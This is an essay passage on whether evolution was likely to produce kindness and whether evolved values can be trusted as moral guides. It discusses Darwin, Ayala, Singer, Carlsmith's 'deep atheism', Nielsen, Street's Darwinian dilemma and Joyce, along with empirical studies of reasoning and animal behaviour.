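Darwin's account includes two further influences, language and habit. Once people could talk, they could tell one another how to behave, and anyone with sympathy would care about the others' approval. Habit then made it easier to obey. Conscience gets much of its content this way, and Darwin did not think that content had to be admirable. He wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. He also noted that many men had felt agonies of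 shame after refusing to fight a duel.

Darwin's argument is weak where it claims that selfish desires fade while social feelings last. He admitted that the wish for another man's property may be as persistent as any desire, but replied that the satisfaction of owning something is usually weaker than the desire for it was. Grudges can also last for decades. He relied, too, on travellers' tales about "savages", which are poor evidence of what early humans felt. Even so, he explained why a thief whom nobody suspects may still feel worse the next morning, which theories of reputation do not explain.

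### Whether selection favoured moral judgement itself

In *The Difference of Being Human*, the evolutionary biologist Ayala (2010) argued that moral judgement follows from three abilities: anticipating the consequences of one's actions, valuing some outcomes above others, and choosing between alternatives. He thinks natural selection did not originally favour moral judgement itself. Shooting an enemy, for example, is a moral matter because the man aiming the gun knows what the bullet will do, can prefer one outcome to the other and could put the gun down.

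Ayala argues that selection favoured these abilities because they helped people to make tools. Someone who chips a stone into a knife has to imagine using the knife before it exists. Once human ancestors could connect means with ends, they could also foresee how their actions would affect other people, and they began to judge those actions. Ayala therefore considers moral judgement a by-product of intelligence. He distinguishes it from moral codes, which he attributes to culture, much as people have a biological capacity for language but learn English or Chinese from their culture.

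Others think selection favoured morality directly. Ayala's *Evolution and Value* (2014) opens with a remark by the palaeontologist G. G. Simpson, who considered morality a biological adaptation that humans needed for their way of life. Richerson and Boyd's idea that norms favour people who find them easy to follow is part of the theory of gene–culture coevolution, which adds that those people's emotions then made more demanding norms possible. Michael Tomasello's related account, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), is that early humans had to forage together, chose partners who did their share and came to hold themselves to the same standards.

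A poor judge of character could easily have left fewer children. Ayala objects that merely judging an act good or evil is unlikely to affect how many descendants a person has, since only behaviour does that. But in the model of reputation by Pacheco and colleagues, a person has to judge who deserves help, and a mistake damages her own standing. People who voice their judgements also influence whom others help, avoid or punish.

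He also argues that moral codes vary too much and change too quickly for genes and norms to have evolved together, because that process would have made morality more uniform. His comparison with language weakens this argument, because languages also vary greatly and can change within a few generations, yet selection may well have favoured the capacity to learn them.

The by-product account has a bigger gap, because none of Ayala's three abilities (anticipating, evaluating and choosing) involves caring about anyone. The general is better at all three than most people. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking account of others sympathetically, and attributes human empathy to advanced intelligence. But prairie voles groom distressed partners despite having little intelligence, and clever psychopaths feel little for their victims.

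Ayala says Darwin held a similar view. But Darwin's prediction concerned animals that already had social instincts, which he thought natural selection had produced. Darwin's version seems more likely to be right. Intelligence probably turned an existing concern for others into judgements about how to treat them, and selection may then have improved those judgements. Ayala allows for this last step, since he accepts that a moral sense that began as a by-product could later become an adaptation by encouraging cooperation.

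### Experiments on wise reasoning

King Solomon was famous for settling other people's disputes but managed his own affairs badly. Grossmann and Kross tested whether most people also reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own. They asked 104 students to imagine either that their own partner had confessed to sleeping with a close friend, or that this had happened to their best friend. The students described how the situation might develop and rated how much they wanted more information, how far they had considered everyone's perspective and how important it was to seek a compromise. The researchers combined these answers into a score for wise reasoning, with an average of about zero. Students who thought about a friend's relationship averaged 0.49, and those who thought about their own averaged −0.51. Whose problem it was accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores.

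A second experiment, with 120 students, tested a possible remedy. Some thought about the betrayal using "I" and "me", while others used names and words such as "she", even when the problem was their own. People who thought about their own problem in the third person reasoned more wisely than those who used "I", and about as wisely as people who considered a friend's problem. An online repeat with 469 American adults, who imagined a different kind of betrayal, found a similar but weaker pattern. Whether the problem was one's own or someone else's accounted for about 5% of the variation, compared with 12% among the students, and using the third person accounted for 1.5%, compared with 6%.

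Grossmann and Kross's conclusion that this kind of distance eliminates the gap is too strong. In the pooled samples, the remaining difference was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.98 to 1.28, so a large difference was still possible. The scoring is also debatable because it treats readiness to compromise as wise, though a woman whose partner has slept with her friend may be wise to leave him. What people say about an imagined betrayal may also differ from what they do after a real one.

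Huynh and colleagues (2017) found the gap again in *The wisdom in virtue*. Their 623 participants endorsed wise strategies more strongly for other people's conflicts than for their own. The gap disappeared among those who cared most about pursuing virtue, which meant living up to personal ideals and contributing to others. Aristotle would have expected this, although people who like to think of themselves as virtuous may also like to endorse advice that sounds wise. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, investigated whether mood and the ability to look beyond oneself help produce the gap.

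If the effect is real, people who reason foolishly about their own lives often have the ability to do better. This makes sense if human reasoning evolved among people who had to look after their own interests, since a forager who was perfectly impartial in a quarrel over meat might have ended up with less of it.

### What grandmothers can explain

Most female mammals can bear young until near the end of their lives, but women often live for decades after their last birth. In 1957 George Williams suggested that an ageing mother might do better to look after the children she already had than to risk another pregnancy. Kristen Hawkes, James O'Connell and Nicholas Blurton Jones developed a version of this idea, now known as the grandmother hypothesis, from their work with the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. Older Hadza women spent long hours digging up tubers that small children could not dig. When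 a mother was busy with a newborn, her older children's growth depended on how much their grandmother foraged.

A woman's relatedness to her child is 1/2 and to her grandchild 1/4. Selection would therefore favour forgoing one more surviving child only if this added more than two surviving grandchildren. But once a woman can no longer bear children, even one extra grandchild is a gain, so selection can favour a longer and more vigorous old age. Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues (2004) found evidence of this benefit in Finnish and Canadian church records from before modern medicine. Women had about two extra grandchildren for every decade they lived beyond 50, though some of this may be due to wealth or good health that ran in the family.

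In 2023 Brian Wood and colleagues reported that female chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda commonly outlive their fertility, although daughters usually leave the group and grandmothers seem to give little help. Long life after menopause can apparently have causes other than help from grandmothers, such as plentiful food and few predators.

The hypothesis can explain why human groups included people with sixty years of experience. It does not explain why those people should be wise, since digging tubers takes strength and persistence more than judgement. Old people can also be useful for what they remember. Lauren Brent and colleagues (2015) found that female killer whales past breeding age often led their groups in search of salmon, especially in years when it was scarce. A whale who remembers where to find fish has valuable knowledge, but this is different from the ability to judge what matters.

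Grossmann and Kross found that adults aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely than those aged 20 to 40 about their own conflicts or those of friends and family. Earlier research had found that older people reasoned more wisely about conflicts among strangers. If selection had favoured grandmothers for wise advice to their families, we might expect older people to reason best about their relatives' troubles. The participants were American internet users rather than Hadza grandmothers, so the result does not rule out the idea, but it does make the simple version, in which humans evolved long lives because of wise old women, look unlikely.

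### Whether reasoning extends concern

Darwin thought that as tribes merged into nations, "the simplest reason" would lead each person to extend his sympathy to fellow citizens he had never met. Only an artificial barrier would then stop that sympathy from reaching people of every nation. He considered kindness to animals one of the latest moral acquisitions. A few people would practise it first, and it would spread by teaching and example. He doubted that such virtues had spread mainly, or perhaps at all, because the people who had them left more offspring.

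Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes how reasoning might widen moral concern. A man who wants a larger share of the meat cannot persuade others just by saying it would be good for him. He has to give a reason they could accept, such as that he did most of the hunting, and the same reason will support someone else's claim when that person does most of the hunting. In this way people learn to treat their own interests as no more important than those of others in the group. Someone may then notice that, from an impartial point of view, her group is only one among many, and that animals can suffer too. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step on cannot tell in advance how far it will take them. Mathematics developed in a similar way. It began with counting, which was useful to our ancestors, and led to results that gave no reproductive advantage, such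 as the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

This argument does not compel agreement the way a mathematical proof does. Someone who realises that strangers are no different from his neighbours could become consistent by caring less about his neighbours. He also doesn't contradict himself if he says that his family matters more to him and that other people's families may matter more to them. So reasoning can widen concern only in someone who already has some, and the escalator depends on the sympathy that Darwin started with.

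Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved to persuade others and to assess their attempts at persuasion. People are quick to find arguments for what they already believe and easily satisfied with their own. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, had people solve logical problems and explain their answers. They later showed each participant one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument. This resembles the gap that Grossmann and Kross found. Batson's students, who kept the pleasant task after tossing a coin, show that an excuse can make it easier to act selfishly. Perhaps moral reasoning mostly justifies what we already wanted to do.

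But arguments would be useless for persuasion if listeners accepted bad ones as readily as good ones. In the Trouche experiments, people were more likely to reject their own argument when it was invalid than when it was valid. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle that only 9% solved alone, while 75% of small groups solved it by talking it through. So people who argue to win can end up with conclusions that none of them started with. Singer's process also starts with someone trying to get his way, so it could work even if Mercier and Sperber are right. It works much less well when everyone in the conversation profits from the same practice, as when slaveholders wrote long and learned defences of slavery for one another.

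Animals cannot take part in moral discussion, which makes them a hard test of moral reasoning. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. In the meat group, 43% later agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. The researchers also had campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

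Most of the students kept eating meat, and it is unclear whether the article, the discussion or an optional video caused the change. Few classmates would see what students bought for lunch, so a desire to impress them probably doesn't explain it. The simplest explanation is that some students thought about the argument and changed their behavior slightly for the sake of animals they had no evolutionary reason to help.

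Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that moral progress depends heavily on circumstances. They reject the view that parochial altruism sets a fixed limit on human concern, citing the abolition of slavery and the growth of concern for animals. In their view, people become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs of the dangers that outsiders once posed, such as infection, violence and competition for scarce food. Water fleas similarly grow protective spines or helmets when they detect chemical traces of predators. Where medicine, trade and effective government reduce the dangers, people can safely be more inclusive and revise their norms by reasoning about them. A politician can set this change back by describing refugees as diseased invaders, whether or not they pose any danger.

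The evidence on disease supports only part of this. Joshua Tybur and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than 11,000 people in 30 countries and found that disease and the wish to avoid it were linked more closely to support for traditional norms than to support for keeping other groups down. People can also widen their concern during war, as when Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while fighting Napoleon. Buchanan and Powell could answer that the threat came from the French, not from enslaved Africans. Factory farming is harder for their view to explain, because it developed in some of the richest and safest societies in history. Safety may make it easier for people to extend their concern, but someone still has to raise the question, and others have to be willing to give something up.

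## Whether kindness was a likely outcome of evolution

Buchanan and Powell think that circumstances decide how far human concern extends. But evolution first had to produce creatures capable of such concern, which may have been likely or a matter of luck. People who disagree about this often have different claims in mind. The weakest is that intelligent life tends to evolve cooperation. A stronger claim is that it tends to evolve concern, so that individuals want others to do well for those others' sake. The strongest is that it tends to evolve concern we would recognise as kindness, which reaches beyond relatives and allies.

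Evidence that evolution was likely to produce cooperation does not show that it was likely to produce kindness. Traders could keep every contract because cheats starve, yet not care whether a partner lives or dies once the contract ends. Feeling concern for some others is not enough for kindness either, since parents could adore their own young and still feed them the neighbours' young.

### Wright's argument from repeated evolution

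In his 2002 essay *Does evolution have a moral or spiritual dimension?* (Engelsberg Ideas), the journalist Robert Wright argues that evolution was very likely to eventually produce a species with love, guilt and a sense of justice. He starts from the idea that natural selection tends to raise the upper limit of complexity and intelligence. One reason is arms races between species. When predators become better hunters, selection favours prey that are better at escaping, which in turn favours still better hunters. Many lineages stay simple or become simpler, but the cleverest species alive at any time tends to be cleverer than any that lived long before.

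Wright's prediction is about traits rather than particular lineages. A drought could have wiped out the ancestors of humans, but he thinks some other species would eventually have evolved language, grasping limbs and the other ingredients of human intelligence. He includes altruism towards kin and reciprocal altruism among these ingredients, and notes that both evolved independently more than once. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, where he summarises his book of that name, he imagines an alien who experiences a billion years as a week and sees flight evolve again whenever she kills everything on Earth that can fly. Flight has in fact evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Wright also takes evolution's direction as tentative evidence that it has a purpose, but his argument about likelihood does not depend on this.

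Wright's claim about cooperation is well supported. Hamilton's rule and the conditions for reciprocity do not depend on anything peculiar to Earth, so they should hold wherever creatures reproduce, inherit variations and affect one another's reproduction. His step from cooperation to concern is weaker. Worker bees and Waibel's robots satisfy Hamilton's rule with no sign of love. Wright says that in a species with a complex inner life, altruism towards kin seems to come with love and compassion, and reciprocity with a sense of justice, but humans are his main example of such a species.

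Wright thinks that human culture tends to widen moral concern, because trade and technology make distant people depend on one another. This dependence may explain why people treat foreign customers better than their ancestors treated people in the next village, but it gives no reason to expect kindness towards anyone who has nothing to offer. Wright himself doesn't claim that evolution makes creatures good. He counts hatred among the ingredients of morality, and he concedes that only one lineage has produced a species capable of extended moral reflection.

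### Concern in distant lineages

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, so similar social behaviour in the two groups probably evolved separately. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar found in 2010 that after a fight between ravens, bystanders often approached the victim and preened or sat beside it, especially if they had a close relationship with it. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern gave African grey parrots tokens that only a neighbouring bird could exchange for food. Seven of the eight parrots passed tokens to their neighbour without training, although they got nothing for it at the time. Blue-headed macaws rarely did so, and ravens had done little to help in a similar test.

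These birds show that something like concern can evolve outside mammals, although their motives are as hard to establish as those of voles and rats. But birds and mammals both inherited oxytocin-family hormones and many of the same brain structures from a common ancestor, which may have made attachment easier to evolve a second time.

The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and octopuses evolved large brains independently. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, but most live alone and many eat smaller members of their own species. A mother usually guards her eggs until they hatch and then dies, so her young get no further care. Intelligence alone evidently doesn't produce much concern for others. The animals that seem to show concern mostly raise dependent young or keep the same companions for years.

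A defender of Wright could reply that octopuses will never build a civilisation, because each one has to learn almost everything for itself in a life of a few years. A species that accumulates knowledge probably needs long childhoods and adults who tolerate being copied. If so, the species most likely to ask about the origin of kindness would also be among those most likely to feel some concern for others. This argument is plausible, but it accounts only for concern for the young and for familiar companions.

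### What human societies agree on

If nearly all human societies valued the same things, that might be evidence that evolution reliably produces those values. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, which an earlier project had chosen to represent the world's regions. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

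Of 962 such judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages about the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The near-unanimity is striking, but the method made approval easy to find, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted. The researchers could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse.

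More seriously, the study hardly measured kindness. It counted taking revenge as reciprocating and going to war as helping one's group. The accounts contained plenty of praise for sharing and generosity, but the coders often couldn't tell whether people meant generosity to relatives, friends or anyone, so they left much of it out. The psychologist Paul Bloom added, in a comment published with the study, that rats and dogs also cooperate but presumably have no notion of right and wrong. The need to cooperate therefore cannot by itself explain why humans moralise.

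In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies. They built a dictionary for each value, with terms such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and used a computer to count those terms in 9,653 paragraphs. They also ran the program on the original 60 societies to compare its results with those of the human coders. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

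| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, program | All 256, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the program also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program finds values too often. Human coders had identified family values in 138 of the 2,436 paragraphs used for the comparison. The program picked out 110 of these and 469 others. Alfano and colleagues reason that it probably overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the values should be about as common in the 196 new societies as in the first 60. That seems reasonable, but counting words is a better way to tell what a passage is about than what people approve of. One passage they give as an example of fairness describes Greek villagers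 who draw lots because they think nobody, even a brother, can be impartial where his own interests are involved. In another, which they list as an apparent counter-example, the !Kung San attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead.

Even perfect data from every society on Earth would not show that evolution tends to produce these values. All living humans descend from the same ancestral population, and neighbouring societies borrow from one another, so human societies count as a single case of moral evolution. The studies do suggest that, once humans had these values, herding, farming and commerce did not easily remove them.

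### Replaying evolution

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. His example was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old. Many of its animals looked like nothing alive today, and Gould thought that nobody examining them when they were alive could have predicted which would leave descendants. He concluded that nothing like humans would appear in most replays.

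Simon Conway Morris, whose work on these fossils Gould had praised, came to the opposite conclusion in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and *Life's Solution* (2003). He emphasised convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, independently evolved eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a retina. Conway Morris thought that the number of workable designs is limited, and that something like human intelligence would therefore almost certainly evolve on a suitable planet, although suitable planets might be rare. Later research also linked many of the strangest Burgess animals to living groups, which weakened Gould's case. But Conway Morris's examples are all designs that recurred, so we can't use them to estimate how many useful designs evolved only once.

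Richard Lenski has come closest to carrying out the replay. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of bacteria from a single strain and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,500 generations. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly from the later samples, so it depended on some earlier genetic change. However, in 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained the same ability many times, sometimes within a dozen generations, by giving bacteria little to live on except citrate. How often an outcome evolves can therefore depend on how strongly selection favors it.

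Cooperation seems more like faster growth, since selection can favour it in many ways and from many starting points. Human kindness may be more like feeding on citrate. If the theories in earlier sections are right, kindness required apes with slow-growing young, mothers who accepted help, language, and probably weapons that let the weak resist bullies. Nobody knows how often such conditions occur together, or whether other conditions would also have produced kindness.

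### Bees and baby-eaters

In late summer or autumn, worker honeybees drive the drones out of the hive to die. The drones' only task is to mate, so after the mating season they just eat honey that the colony needs for the winter. Darwin had this kind of behaviour in mind when he wrote that if people were reared like hive-bees, sisters would feel bound to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. These people would have a conscience, but it would differ from ours. Philosophers have since used the bee example to argue against moral realism.

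The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. In his second edition, Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls. Both points have some merit. People have often come to condemn customs that their ancestors thought necessary, but they first had to feel some sympathy for the victims, and a bee's descendants might feel none for drones.

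Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea further in his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), in which humans meet crystalline aliens who eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer. The aliens sincerely believe in the practice and keep it after they become able to change themselves. Their closest word to "good" means "to eat children".

Elsewhere Yudkowsky cited a real experiment as an example of such behaviour. He wrote that when the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected the beetle groups with the smallest populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, checked the paper Yudkowsky cited and found no such result. According to its chart, adults from these groups ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the control beetles. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention a better example, burying beetles, in their comment on the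 study by Curry and colleagues. These beetles care for their larvae but also kill some and feed them to the rest.

The aliens cooperate and are as sincere about their duties as any human, so they show that sincerity is not enough for kindness. Because the species is invented, it isn't evidence of how often evolution would produce such a morality. There is some reason to think it would be rare, since a parent who has to recognise and care for the surviving children would probably respond to the same cues in those who don't survive. But selection could weaken that response if it reduced parents' reproductive success enough, and Singer's kind of reasoning could do little to restore it where sympathy was missing.

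### Deep atheism and optimistic cosmism

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence alone as sources of goodness. Like other atheists, a deep atheist denies that a good God created the world, but also does not expect the world to turn out well for some other reason, such as evolution heading somewhere good or clever beings working out what is right.

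Carlsmith's argument about nature is informal. If you shake a box of sand, you shouldn't expect a sandcastle, because very few arrangements of sand are sandcastles. If goodness also requires a particular arrangement, you shouldn't expect it without some further reason. Carlsmith points out that this depends on what you value, since someone who wanted only an absence of suffering would be happy with almost any box of sand. He also says that evidence quickly overrides such starting assumptions, just as learning that his name is Joe overrides the low odds that any given person is called Joe.

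On intelligence, he follows David Hume, who thought that reason serves desires and does not create them. Carlsmith said in a 2024 lecture at Stanford that a chess program will not decide to help the meek instead, however good it becomes at chess. We expect advanced aliens to agree with us about mathematics, but a deep atheist does not expect them to agree about ethics. If aliens did agree with us about ethics, a species' starting point would matter less, because even intelligent bees might reason their way to kindness.

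According to Carlsmith, a deep atheist thinks goodness comes from what people already care about. Evolution produced creatures who value pleasure, love and friendship, and these things are within their reach because the creatures evolved among them.

Deep atheism is a sensible warning against assuming that kindness had to evolve, but it does not show that kindness was unlikely. Natural selection favours helping others under known conditions, rather than arranging traits at random as shaking a box arranges sand. In the lecture, Carlsmith himself called the argument about random arrangements "a hazy intuition". He also said that human choices are part of nature, so the nature that produced smallpox also includes the people who eradicated it.

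In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen responds with a position he calls optimistic cosmism. He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent or even hostile, but he is surprised that it allows tiny physical systems such as humans to understand their surroundings and make them safer. We can easily imagine universes where no creature could do this. In ours, immune systems, courts and armies can protect friendly places the size of a city or even a planet, at least for a while.

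Nielsen also asks whether friendliness is peculiar to life on Earth. Many mammals are friendly to their companions, but sharks show little that we would recognise as empathy. Lions seem to divide other animals into friends, prey and those that don't interest them. Mammals' friendliness may be a quirk of one evolutionary path, or evolution may tend to produce friendliness wherever competition goes on for long enough, because it is such an effective strategy. In that case, aliens might feel friendship and love too. Nielsen leaves the question open and calls his notes speculative.

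Nielsen's position is compatible with most of Carlsmith's. Nielsen shows that kindness is possible in our universe, which we knew because kind people exist, and gives good reasons to be amazed by it. This doesn't show that kindness was likely, since something possible may almost never happen. He also worries that civilisations may tend to discover technologies that destroy them, which would make even successful friendly places short-lived.

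### What a single case can support

Suppose we picked one species at random from all those in the universe that think about ethics, and it turned out to be kind. This would be weak evidence that kindness is common among them. If we began by treating every proportion of kind species as equally likely, our average estimate would rise from one half to two thirds. But the range would still be wide, with a 95% chance that the proportion lies between 16% and 99%.

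Even this overstates what we can learn from ourselves, because the calculation works only if we pick the trait before looking at the species, and we chose to ask about kindness after seeing that humans have it. One of Yudkowsky's aliens could do the same calculation about eating children and also arrive at two thirds. If no species does both, the two estimates can't both be right.

We also cannot infer from our own existence whether evolution produces beings who care about anything on one living planet in ten or one in ten billion. Only such beings ask where their values came from, so everyone who asks lives on a planet where such beings evolved, however rare those planets are. Nielsen similarly notes in a footnote that people can only ponder how friendly the universe is if it is friendly enough to contain them.

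Evidence from other animals is less subject to this problem. Ravens attend to the losers of fights and parrots give tokens to other parrots. Humans would still be here to ask the question if these birds did neither, so their behavior is informative. A few such species are better evidence about what evolution tends to produce than another two hundred human societies would be. Octopuses, which became clever without becoming noticeably kind, are useful evidence for the same reason.

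## Whether evolved values can be trusted as moral guides

The likelihood that evolution would produce a value does not show whether the value should be trusted. A mother could know the exact odds of evolution producing kind creatures and still be unable to infer from them whether her child deserves her concern. A liking for sugar was almost inevitable but may be a poor guide, and an improbable value may still be worth trusting. Some Victorian writers thought that an evolutionary origin counted in a value's favour, but many philosophers now worry that it counts against the value.

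### Spencer and his critics

Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought evolution showed where morality was heading. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he wrote that we call conduct good when it is more evolved and bad when it is less so. To him, the most evolved conduct prolongs and enriches the actor's own life, raises children successfully and helps other people do the same. He expected people to become so well adapted to social life that they would enjoy helping one another, as parents already enjoy caring for their children.

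Spencer was too hopeful because he relied heavily on the inheritance of acquired habits, which led him to think that generations who practised sympathy would pass more of it on. Natural selection does not guarantee this, since altruists die out if they are as likely as everyone else to interact with selfish individuals. Spencer also drew harsh political conclusions. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed public relief for the poor, partly because it kept alive people whom nature would otherwise remove, though he approved of private charity.

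In his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley argued that an account of how good and bad tendencies evolved can't tell us why we should prefer the good ones, since thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. He added that "fittest" misleads people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley sometimes wrote as if morality were at war with nature, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that sympathy evolved too. But his main point still holds, because selection produced both sympathy and cruelty, so being a product of selection can't be what makes sympathy better.

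G. E. Moore raised a more general objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. People can sensibly ask it, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing. Moore also noticed that Spencer wavered, holding elsewhere that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, pleasure is the standard, and studying evolution can at best help us get more of it.

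Moore's test proves less than he thought, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness may likewise turn out to be a natural property. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, while Spencer gave no comparable reason to think that being good is the same as being more evolved.

In the London Review of Books in 1992, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished judging progress by the quality of the species that evolution produces from judging it by the quality of the lives that creatures can lead. People who judge species usually rely on fitness, which Sen found awkward even for this purpose. One type may outcompete another in a warm climate but lose to it in a cold one. Type A may also outcompete B, and B outcompete C, without A being able to outcompete C, as happens with tennis players. The winners have also outcompeted only the rivals they happened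 to face.

Sen objected more seriously that fitness has no necessary connection with a life worth living. If tyrants kept a human population in inhuman conditions until it evolved into hardy, fast-breeding and useful slaves, that would be progress by the measure of reproductive success. He pointed out that people already do this to the animals they eat.

Sen argued that we can judge evolution with minds that evolution made, because the origin of a faculty doesn't limit its use. Colour vision may have helped our ancestors to find prey, but we can use it to look at a Cézanne. We also don't approve of everything evolution gave us. Pain is a useful signal, but we would still prefer to do without it. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer, wrote to the magazine that evolution has enabled us to analyse its game but cannot let us leave the field and watch as disinterested spectators. Sen was right that we can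 use evolved reasoning to criticise evolution, but Bowyer's image suggests a harder problem: the values we use in that criticism may themselves come from evolution.

### Street's dilemma

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. If they are right, torturing a prisoner for fun would be wrong even if everyone had evolved to approve of it and went on approving after careful thought. The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how evolved creatures came to know such truths. Hers is a debunking argument, meaning one that treats the origin of a belief as a reason to stop trusting it. It covers all practical values, including the value of one's own survival:

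1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Either this influence is related to the independent truths about value, or it is not.
3. If it is not, our values are probably mostly mistaken, unless we were extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it is, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realists must therefore accept either sweeping scepticism or bad science, so we should give up realism.

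To show how much selection influenced us, Street lists judgements that people accept almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. She then considers opposite judgements, such as that a man's kindness to us is a reason to harm him, and argues that people who held them would have left few descendants. Curry and colleagues' survey of 60 societies fits her claim, since it found almost unanimous approval of helping relatives and returning favours.

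She thinks selection acted on simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than on explicit moral beliefs, which differ between people mostly because of culture and upbringing. People later built their judgements on these tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might have felt they should kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not have held it against them.

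If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, Street argues, letting it shape our values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat could land there, but nobody should count on it. Realists may answer that people can correct the values they inherited by thinking critically about them. Street replies that we can test a value only against the facts and our other values, so if selection distorted nearly all our values, we would be using some mistaken values to correct others.

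Realists could say instead that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce, much as recognising predators did. Street calls this the tracking account. She prefers an "adaptive link" account, on which a value simply connects a situation with a useful response. Just as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface, the feeling that we ought to return favours makes us help those who helped us. Parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them. Adding that their belief was true explains nothing further. Predators are different, because we can't explain why noticing a lion is useful without mentioning that the lion is there and may attack.

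Street's account also covers values that many of us want to reject. People tend to think outsiders count for less, which is what we would expect if selection rewarded helping relatives and people who could return the help. If selection had equipped us to recognise moral truths, we would need a separate explanation for this tendency.

Some realists identify moral truths with ordinary facts that selection could have helped us to detect. David Copp proposed in 2008 that moral truths concern the rules a society needs to survive and live in peace. Creatures that evolved to cooperate would probably get these rules roughly right. Street answered that Copp finds his theory convincing because it suits his own evolved intuitions, so its fit with them is not independent evidence for the theory.

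### Joyce and the origin of moral concepts

Richard Joyce reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He argued that evolution explains why people have moral concepts, such as fairness and guilt, and that psychology and social life explain how people apply them, without reference to moral truths. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this with belief in witches, which we have no reason to share once we can fully explain why people held it.

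Joyce also imagined learning that someone had slipped us a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but if our belief came only from the pill, we would have no right to be sure of it until we checked it another way.

Street wants to keep moral knowledge and give up realism, while Joyce thinks the evolutionary explanation threatens moral knowledge itself. Street would agree with a mother that her child is valuable, in the only sense in which Street thinks anything is valuable. Joyce would not object to the mother's love, but he would advise her to suspend judgement about whether she has a moral duty to her child.

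### Whether reasoning can escape the argument

FitzPatrick denies that evolution explains our moral beliefs as completely as Street and Joyce suppose. Someone might believe that human trafficking is wrong because it causes terrible suffering and violates its victims' rights. If these features do make it wrong, she holds the belief because she has recognised what makes it true. Selection didn't favour our ancestors for grasping moral truths or quantum physics, but it gave them general abilities that their descendants learned to use for other purposes. He similarly replies to Joyce that a crude idea of fairness may have evolved for reasons unconnected with truth, but people have since refined it and can argue that race-based voting laws are unfair. A sceptic has to find a fault in that argument, whatever the history of the concept.

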